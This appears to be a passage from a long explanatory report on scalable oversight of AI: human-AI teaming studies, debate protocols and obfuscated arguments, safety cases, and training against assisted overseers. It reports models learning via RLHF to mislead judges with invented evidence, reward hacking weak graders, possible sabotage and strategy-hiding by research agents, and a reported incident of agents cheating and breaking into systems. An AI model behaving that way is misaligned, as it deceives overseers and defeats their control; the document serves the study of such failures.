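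In another example, people had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. One reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched. Gemini's suggested answers to the sub-tasks were that the user had not mentioned a film, that the closing question was therefore irrelevant, and that the other reply was better overall. The last sub-task was the original question with an answer filled in. All three people who saw these answers agreed with them, while all three unaided people chose the reply with the film question, which the user had preferred. The film may have come up earlier in the conversation, but nobody could see that part.

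Sub-tasks could also mislead people when the model had the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Gemini answered Nicolas Winding Refn, which was correct, but the three people working on the question saw only its intermediate steps. Each started from a different suggested fact and chose a different wrong director.

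People often had little to do except approve the model's work, much as the programmers who used CriticGPT mostly filtered its comments. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the sub-tasks, and it left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. The experiment was therefore more a test of reviewing a completed form than of dividing up a hard question.

The comparison between people with and without help is also observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people at random. For the household-robot task, 11 people worked unaided and 43 had sub-tasks, so differences between the groups may explain some of the result. But both kinds of help had the same effect, and Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people verdicts with reasoning.

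Shi and colleagues report two problems that distorted their comparisons at first. They had about seven unaided answers to each factual question but only three from people with help. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the help looked worse than it was. On the cultural questions, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the others, which made sub-tasks look better than they were. They corrected both problems before calculating the results above.

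### Knowing when to ask a person

A correction is useful only if someone knows when to accept it. The usual method, which Jain and colleagues used, is to send a question to people when the model's confidence is low. Shi and colleagues tested many versions of this method across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. For each combination, they kept whichever rule did best on the test questions, which should make the method look better than it is. On average, it still scored 0.3 points below the better of people and the model alone.

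A confidence score can be accurate without being informative. Researchers call a score calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is right on 69% of questions and gives 69% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which questions to send to people. That requires lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones.

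AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Shi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. In the May 2026 study, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of estimating GPT-5-mini's confidence, and all of them scored close to 0.5 on the deception tasks.

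Unfortunately, these are the tasks on which an overseer would most want to know when to step in. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time. In 39 cases involving unsafe instructions to household robots, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a rule based on its consistency kept the wrong answer.

A model's low confidence does not always mean that people will do better. On cultural questions where Sonnet's five answers were split, only people were right on 33 and only Sonnet was right on 17. On logic and reasoning puzzles where its answers were split, only people were right on 11 and only Sonnet was right on 17. A good rule would have to predict both people's accuracy and the model's.

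The researchers also asked a model to decide from each question's text whether people or AI should answer it. They based its instructions on patterns in the May study; for example, people were good at noticing emotional manipulation, while models were better at tracing technical sabotage. Compared with using AI alone, assigning questions this way raised accuracy by about five points on a set of questions about lying but lowered it by about seven on the cultural questions, so the patterns seem to depend heavily on the task.

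### Why fact-checking came out ahead

The table compares the best combination in each study with people alone and the model alone. The last row uses Sonnet and the questions held back for testing.

| Study | Model alone | People alone | Best combination | Perfect choice between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, October 2025 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% | Not reported |
| Nine sources, May 2026 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
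| Oversight tasks, October 2026 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The two later studies fell about ten points short of the possible gain, so a lack of useful human judgements cannot fully explain the weak results. The type of task seems to matter a great deal. Even in the studies with weak results overall, combining answers worked best on questions that people could look up. On factual search questions, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, and Shi and colleagues raised it from 81.2% to 86.2% by combining Sonnet with unaided people. A person with a search engine can find a fact that the model missed, but someone judging a logic puzzle or a chatbot's tone has only the same text as the model.

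The result also depends on how strong the model is. On the same factual questions, with the same people, Gemini scored 89.2% alone, and adding people raised this only to 89.6%. As models improve, people may have less to add on tasks like this. None of these experiments used today's strongest models, so the gains could already be smaller than the figures suggest. Most participants were lay people, and an expert might add more. A tunnelling engineer, for example, might correct mistakes in a cost estimate that neither a model nor a crowd would notice.

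The form of the help is probably another reason. People did best when they were given material to judge and worst when they were given conclusions to accept. The chatbot experiment fits this pattern because participants chose their own questions and often put off asking for an answer. Bowman and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to have people commit to a judgement before they see any advice, or to show them evidence without a verdict.

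It's not obvious what such evidence would look like outside fact-checking. For a suspicious conversation, a model might mark the passages where the assistant asks for personal details and leave the person to decide what they mean. But choosing the passages already takes judgement, and a model that missed the deception would mark the wrong ones.

### Judgements as training data

When assisted judgements become training data, the kinds of mistakes they contain matter as well as the number. The sub-task figures show why a higher total may not be enough. Suppose people judge 1,000 questions like those in the October 2026 study, and their judgements then replace Gemini's answers.

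| | Gemini's mistakes corrected | Gemini's right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 132 | 142 |
| People with sub-tasks | 80 | 69 |

The people with sub-tasks got 11 more answers right than Gemini, while unaided people got 10 fewer. But the two groups' mistakes may affect training differently. Training can smooth out scattered mistakes, but mistakes people adopt from the model are more likely to follow a pattern, and training on them would reinforce the model's existing errors. Unaided people also make some mistakes that follow a pattern, as the fact-checkers did, so which set of judgements is better for training could differ from task to task. To find out, researchers would need to train one model on each set and compare the models, which none of these teams did.

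## Can a series of plausible steps hide a false conclusion?

Debate is a way to use a large tree of sub-questions while reading only one path through it. In the tree with three sub-questions per question and five levels, the official would not have to read all 243 answers in the bottom row.

### One path through the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through a game in which two of them answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most useful true things, and training rewards that model. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one model suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can settle that point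 without reading a full comparison of beaches and temperatures.

The same idea works on a tree of claims. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with three claims that together would prove it. At least one of them must be false. An opponent that knows which claim is false can challenge it, and the model then has to defend it with three more claims, at least one of which must also be false. After five challenges, the official has followed only one path through the tree, and the dispute has reached something the official can check, such as whether page 212 gives a certain figure.

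Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose a debater claims there are 170. The rules require it to say how many of them lie below 500. If it gives the true figure, 95, it is claiming 75 primes in the upper half, where there are only 73. The opponent points to the upper half, and the debater has to split that range in turn. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime, without having to count any primes. For primes up to a million, 20 rounds are enough.

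In theory, a judge who can only do quick checks could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes all of NP and probably much more. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation with s elementary operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits.

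These results assume that both debaters play perfectly. In the prime-counting game, the opponent must know the true count for every range so that it can always tell which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues' hope for real debaters depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument without knowing the answer. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them, but they had no remedy for the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater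 could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate, even when both knew that the conclusion was false.

The recipe is simple. Suppose the rail line will lose money, but a debater has to argue that it will pay for itself. The debater picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, such as that the line will carry more than 40,000 passengers a day, and argues in two steps:

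1. The line will carry more than 40,000 passengers a day.
2. If it does, it will pay for itself.

Since the conclusion is false, one of the steps must be wrong. The first is wrong if fewer passengers come than claimed, and the second is wrong if that many do come. An opponent who is sure that the line will lose money may have no idea which step is wrong. The debater can split each step again in the same way. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic in which exactly one of the final steps is false, however many times the debater splits them. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

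When every step of an argument is plausible but its conclusion is false, a judge who examines it step by step sees nothing wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and our best estimate is that each step is 99% likely to be true. The chance that the whole argument holds still depends on how the doubts about the steps are related.

| How the doubts are related | Chance that all 100 steps hold |
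|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false, and nobody knows which | 0% |
| The doubts are independent | 37% |
| All the doubts have the same cause, so the steps stand or fall together | 99% |

A few random checks are as unlikely to find the only flaw in an argument as the only omission from a summary. They work better when the argument can tolerate a few mistakes. If a 100-step argument failed only when at least 20 steps were false, ten random checks would find a false step in a failed argument about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support arguments that are either small or robust in this way, and they think many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

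The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. The published partial honest arguments already had about 30 claims with less than half of each tree filled in. At the bottom of these trees, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater can also object that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is the same objection an honest debater makes to an obfuscated one. Rules that let this objection win would make it impossible to defend a long true argument, but without it there is no way to defeat a long false one.

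The problem seems to come from expert knowledge that doesn't split easily into steps. A physicist may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer because it fits a familiar pattern. But an explicit argument for a lay judge is structured differently from that reasoning, so knowing the answer does little to help the physicist find the faulty step.

The experiments were informal and used a small group of debaters, and the team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Someone with more time might have found them.

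### Why amplification has the same weakness

Barnes and Christiano expected obfuscated arguments to also limit amplification, which relies on a tree of sub-questions that nobody reads in full. In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question that includes sub-questions the model cannot answer. The resulting tree can give a wrong answer and still look the same as a good tree, unless someone expands all of it.

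Suppose an official asks whether a river tunnel is safe, and copies of a model answer 100 sub-questions about seals, pumps and soil. They rate each answer as very likely true. If all of them have to be right, the official needs to know how the doubts about them are related, which the individual answers don't show. A vote among copies would not help, because copies that cannot tell where the flaw is will agree that each answer is probably right.

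When a model only imitates the group's answers, nothing rewards it for splitting questions misleadingly, so obfuscation would presumably arise by accident. Reinforcement learning on the overseer's approval is riskier because it favours any style of argument in which overseers fail to find mistakes. In debate, there is at least an opponent looking for these mistakes.

### Committing to a meaning, or writing everything down

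Cross-examination, a rule from the 2020 experiments, deals with ambiguity. A debater might say early on that the rail line is "affordable" and decide what this means only when challenged. To prevent this, the system saves a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. The debater therefore has to settle on a meaning in advance or risk contradicting itself. The debaters in the experiments were people, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

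Cross-examination works well against evasion. In theory it also extends debate to problems harder than those in PSPACE, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. It does not expose an obfuscated argument, because such an argument can be clear at every step.

Doubly efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation, but debaters have to write out their entire argument in a form that people could check, so no flaw can remain in an unwritten part of the tree. For the transit file, this would mean supplying every calculation and piece of evidence. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains why this is a serious restriction. A model's own route to an answer may be short, while the version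 that people can judge is far too long for the model to produce.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent be able to locate the error. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them, both individually and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and at the last level a person's judgement decides who was right.

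Consider again the 100 steps with one error that neither side can find. (The real protocol splits a claim into a few pieces at a time, but the principle is the same.) The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true and adds that one of them is false, so the conclusion fails. To profit, the prover has to bet that one of these figures is too low. It wins 0.01 if the chosen step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so its average gain is

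0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover gains nothing from a flaw that it cannot locate either, which removes the reward for obfuscation.

If all 100 steps are true, a dishonest estimator can still give the same figures and reject the conclusion. The prover bets that a step deserves more than 99% and is right, but wins only 0.01, so the estimator is barely penalised for denying a true conclusion.

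The protocol guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each sub-answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If 66 of 99 studies support it, 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which corresponds to a 26% chance of error in each. If only 50 support it, one wrong study would overturn the majority.

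| Argument | Doubt per step that can overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree | 26% | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 2% | 50 |
| 100 steps, all of them necessary | 1% | 100 |

The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the tree. In the tree with three sub-questions per question, ρ is 3 if every answer has to be right, so five levels require about 3⁵ = 243 debates, as many as there are answers in the bottom row. Following single paths through this tree therefore saves nothing once the opponent cannot be relied on to find the flaw. It saves a lot where arguments have a wide margin. If every claim rested on 99 others, two-thirds of them favourable, five levels would require about 4⁵ = 1,024 debates, although the bottom row would have more than nine billion answers.

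*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules. The opponent can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if so, the argument loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the argument. A debater who falsely says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so ten random picks would catch the lie about 95% of the time. Honest play is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whereas the 2025 protocol guarantees this only on average over many questions.

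Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but no information about how they reach them, needs about as many queries as theirs. Cleverer rules alone will therefore not greatly reduce the number of queries needed to check fragile arguments.

### Do real arguments have enough margin?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is natural to demand stability, because people should distrust any case that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That seems right for a large body of scientific evidence. Requiring stability rules out most mathematical proofs, since one false step invalidates a proof, but they suggest leaving those to a proof checker such as Lean.

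Close decisions are harder to deal with. When the official's five considerations added up to −1 in favour of the buses, a small change to any of them could have reversed the choice. Many safety claims are fragile too. For example, a tunnel floods if any one of its seals fails. In such cases the protocol rejects the prover's argument, which is the safe way to fail but leaves the official without an answer on the questions where help would be most useful.

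A stable argument must also consist of subclaims that the prover can answer. The 2025 proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so the proof does not show that ordinary training would find it. The first version of the proof also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error. Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with trained language models, using questions about long texts. In *When Debate Fails*, they report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

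### What debates do to judges

Most experiments use short debates with no deep tree, so they test the more basic question of whether hearing two sides helps at all. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design. Two debaters who have read a short story argue for different answers to a question about it, using quotations that the judge, who has not read the story, can trust. For comparison, other judges hear a single adviser, who has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. This setup, called consultancy, stands in for ordinary training on human ratings.

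By 2024, the evidence on whether debate helps judges was mixed. Debates between people did not help in early experiments but did in later ones. Debates between language models helped when the judge could not see the story being debated, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training models to debate.

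*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each question had two possible answers, and the table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the debate.

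| Judge and kind of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People clearly improved, but they started below chance and ended not far above it. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition, that gap could be luck. Confidence was informative. In a pooled sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

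The drop for the small Gemma model fits a finding in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* On code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A weaker judge presumably can't tell a real refutation from one that is merely confident.

People can have the same trouble. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or repeat an early point of emphasis. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at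 least one of six AI judges, so a typical rewrite might have less effect, although training would also select for whatever sways the judge.

Some evidence suggests that truth also has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect described in its title on questions of opinion. This effect may or may not survive heavy training to win.

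The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but the rate fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Training a model against a critic

Debate is a training method, so its most direct test is whether the trained model gives better answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether they were correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic,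 which argued against the solution before the judge voted and received the remaining share as its reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
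|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. The two-point gain is small. The steadiness is more useful, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, and a developer could easily train past that point.

In early trials the critic's criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, so the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that pointed out real mistakes but also wrote in capital letters and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They can tolerate some of this because developers would deploy only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the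 debate. However, a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error in a long argument, which is the kind of error debate is supposed to catch.

None of these experiments required a critic to search a tree of hundreds of steps, so they provide little evidence about how often trained models would produce obfuscated arguments.

### A safety case with missing evidence

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on the method. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset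 the data centre. They worry that it might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The case has four main claims:

1. Debate training has worked, so that neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because the developers keep training the agent on debates about its work.
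4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the agent avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say there is no robust way to rule this out, and they call this a major gap.

The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and, for the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, stable arguments. Their sketch leaves a blank where the evidence of stability should go. Li and colleagues have since developed a stronger protocol that could support this claim, but it works for the same class of stable problems. The second claim also assumes that reading the entire tree would lead to the truth, but some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may not break down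 into arguments. Finally, people must not make systematic mistakes about the claims at the ends of the tree's paths, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts to establish.

The fourth claim depends on the number of errors. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are errors, it makes ten errors. Under the sketch's assumption that each error could be as harmful as possible, the case holds only if serious sabotage would take clearly more than ten bad actions. It fails wherever a single mistake could be disastrous.

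Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They restrict it to factual and conceptual questions about AI research and exclude anything that involves value judgements, so even a completed version would not cover the choice between the rail line and the buses.

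## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the assisted overseer?

Most experiments on oversight measure how well people judge answers that a model has already written, but training changes the answers. A model rewarded for the overseer's approval will write more of what the overseer accepts, including any mistakes the overseer misses. An overseer who judged the model's earlier answers well may therefore judge its later ones badly.

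### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a model drafts transit plans, and officials use AI assistance to decide whether to accept each one. At first, for every 100 sound plans, the model writes one that counts some commuters twice. The officials accept only 80% of the sound plans, because some list awkward costs openly. They accept 95% of the double-counting plans, because the extra passengers make the finances look healthy.

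If each round of training makes each kind of plan more common in proportion to how often officials accept it, the ratio of faulty to sound plans grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, each time. Faulty plans become as common as sound ones after 27 rounds and outnumber them by more than 100 to 1 after 54.

The officials' record at the start would not have revealed the problem, because the double count affected only about 1% of the plans. A rarer fault takes longer to spread. If it begins in one plan per million, faulty plans become as common as sound ones after about 80 rounds. An overseer's average accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out. It matters more whether the model can find any kind of bad answer that scores higher than honest work.

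AI help can reverse the trend for a particular fault. If a critic that looks for double counting lowers the acceptance rate of plans with this fault from 95% to 70%, they become rarer each round, and after 27 rounds there is one for every 3,700 sound plans. But a fault that the critic overlooks will still spread, as double counting did without the critic. This is a simplified picture of training. In practice, the model may never produce a very rare fault, and developers often limit how far it can move from its starting point.

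### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training on human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model. The study used two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

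Once training was complete, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer about a passage was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on inputs of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer or program was produced before or after training.

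| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin. They also became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

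The trained model supported its wrong answers about passages with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but false. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the judges wrote.

The third reward used no human ratings of programs. In a pilot study, the researchers found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts, so a model could gain more approval by passing easy tests than by writing correct programs.

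The judges had little time, and the models are tiny by current standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. Giving the raters more time might not have prevented the effects, though. The raters behind the first row had no time limit, but they rated arguments written by other people or by GPT-4, so they never saw the tricks that the trained model later developed. In iterated amplification, the overseer keeps judging as the model changes, which should help if the overseer can recognise each new trick.

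### Do better graders help?

A helper that adapts to new tricks can limit how much a model exploits the judge, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics. The critic could attack whatever the model was currently writing, which a fixed reward model cannot do. But the critic's reward also came from the judge, and in early trials it learned to win even against correct solutions. A helper trained alongside the model can therefore learn to exploit the judge too.

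Their judge was a model, and human overseers have a further weakness. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who worked from a model's sub-tasks became slightly more accurate but corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. If those people supplied the reward in training, the drop in corrections would probably matter more than the gain in accuracy, because more of the model's usual mistakes would earn approval. So an assistant can make an overseer more accurate on a fixed set of questions and also easier to exploit.

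According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said in a November interview that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

### Knowing what the model knows

Checking that an answer does what someone asked for is easier than checking that it does nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of most plans for making AI safe, gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and see that it works. But it might also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, and no test on cubes would reveal this.

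Christiano calls the skill the overseer needs here informed oversight. The overseer and their helpers must together know whatever the model knows about its own output. Suppose a model picks one of eight growth forecasts because it is the only one that makes the rail line profitable. An official who sees only that forecast may find it reasonable, but would reject it if they knew how the model chose it. Informed oversight doesn't require the group to know everything. If nobody, including the model, knows that the tunnel will flood, the plan is mistaken but the model has not hidden anything.

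A helper less capable than the model might not understand why the model did something, much as a beginner may not see why a grandmaster gave up a piece. Christiano's design therefore keeps the overseeing group more capable than the model. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* explains that each new model should be stronger than the previous one but much weaker than a group of the previous model's copies. The group should then be able to work through everything that went into the new model's plan and recognise any attempt at manipulation.

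Doing this for every answer would take too many resources, so the group audits a random few and imposes a severe penalty when it finds manipulation. Suppose a manipulative answer earns one extra point when it escapes notice, and the group audits 1% of answers. If an audit always detects manipulation, a penalty of more than 99 points makes manipulation lose points on average. If audits detect it half the time, the penalty has to exceed 199 points. Harsher penalties can therefore make up for rare audits, but no penalty is large enough if the auditors don't understand the answers well enough to ever detect manipulation.

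The audit includes questions about why the model acted as it did. The FAQ compares this to a tax inspection, in which a company that lies about its spending risks producing numbers that don't add up. It acknowledges that nothing guarantees the model's explanations will match its actual reasoning, and that describing a model's reasoning in terms people can follow is a major open problem.

A model may be able to spot a problem and still not report it. Saunders and colleagues' summarising model sometimes gave a flawed answer a low score without being able to state a flaw. Christiano suggests letting the helper share the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the helper has access to anything the model has learned. Training would still have to make the helper use that knowledge when it answers questions. He described his own research in 2022 as focused on failures of this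 kind, where the part of a network that plans relies on some fact about the world but the part that answers questions leaves it out.

People could also try to read the knowledge directly from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried this with a detector that had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. The detector did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Those models may not have represented their wrong answers as deceptive, in which case the detector had nothing to detect. This was one detector on small models, but it shows that a method that detects deliberately trained deception may not detect deception that training produces by accident.

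### Good scores for the wrong reason

Even a perfect overseer supplies only a training signal, and many different models could score highly on it. One might draft good transit plans because it aims at good transit. Another might draft equally good plans because it wants approval, or because it has some other goal and has learned that poor plans lead to further training. As long as their plans are the same, they receive the same reward, so nothing in the training favours the first model.

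Outer alignment means that the training signal rewards what people actually want, and inner alignment means that the trained model has adopted that goal. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assesses iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling on both, and observes that earlier work had concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. Help for overseers is aimed mainly at outer alignment. Buhl and colleagues say this explicitly about debate, and they think outer alignment would follow from debate combined with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that the model explores enough strategies in training.

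Christiano made the same distinction in a discussion in December 2022. Supervision with AI help may fail because the evaluations are not good enough, or because the model earns a high reward only to serve some long-term aim and acts on that aim once circumstances change. Better helpers address the first problem, but they can do little about the second unless they can inspect the model's internals or create the circumstances in which it would behave differently.

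The random audits have the same limit. A penalty in reinforcement learning directly discourages only what the model does during training, whereas the FAQ describes a model that knows about the penalty and avoids cheating for fear of it, as a taxpayer might. If a model would slant its plans only for projects worth more than $10 billion, and the largest project in training cost $5 billion, no audit during training will catch it. Christiano proposes searching for situations in which the model would behave badly, or understanding its workings well enough to rule them out. He has always treated this as a separate and difficult task.

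Events in 2026 made it harder to dismiss the worry that models might pursue unintended goals. In an update to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how groups of AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on tasks and broke into other companies' systems in July. We can't tell from these incidents which of the two problems caused them. The agents may have learned to cheat because flawed graders rewarded cheating, which better oversight could fix, or they may have kept some other aim throughout training that even a good grader would have missed.

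### Can good parts make a bad whole?

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of iterated amplification, to which Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky's first objection is that a group of well-meaning copies could produce a harmful plan without any of them noticing. Each copy would work for one day on a small piece of the task, and its good intentions could only affect what it understood. If no copy understood the whole plan, none could notice that it was harmful.

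His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a now outdated way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. The copies are bright, but each starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of its day. He could see only two ways for the group to invent the method. Either some copies would have to understand calculus, which they don't have time to learn, or they would have to follow a procedure that produces the method without their understanding it. If that procedure is dangerous, the copies' good intentions won't prevent it from doing harm.

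A milder version of this already happens in organisations. The FAQ imagines a group that wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One team decides to do this by raising the number of views, and another team, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the number by counting each view three times. Neither team meant any harm, but the result doesn't help the people in charge.

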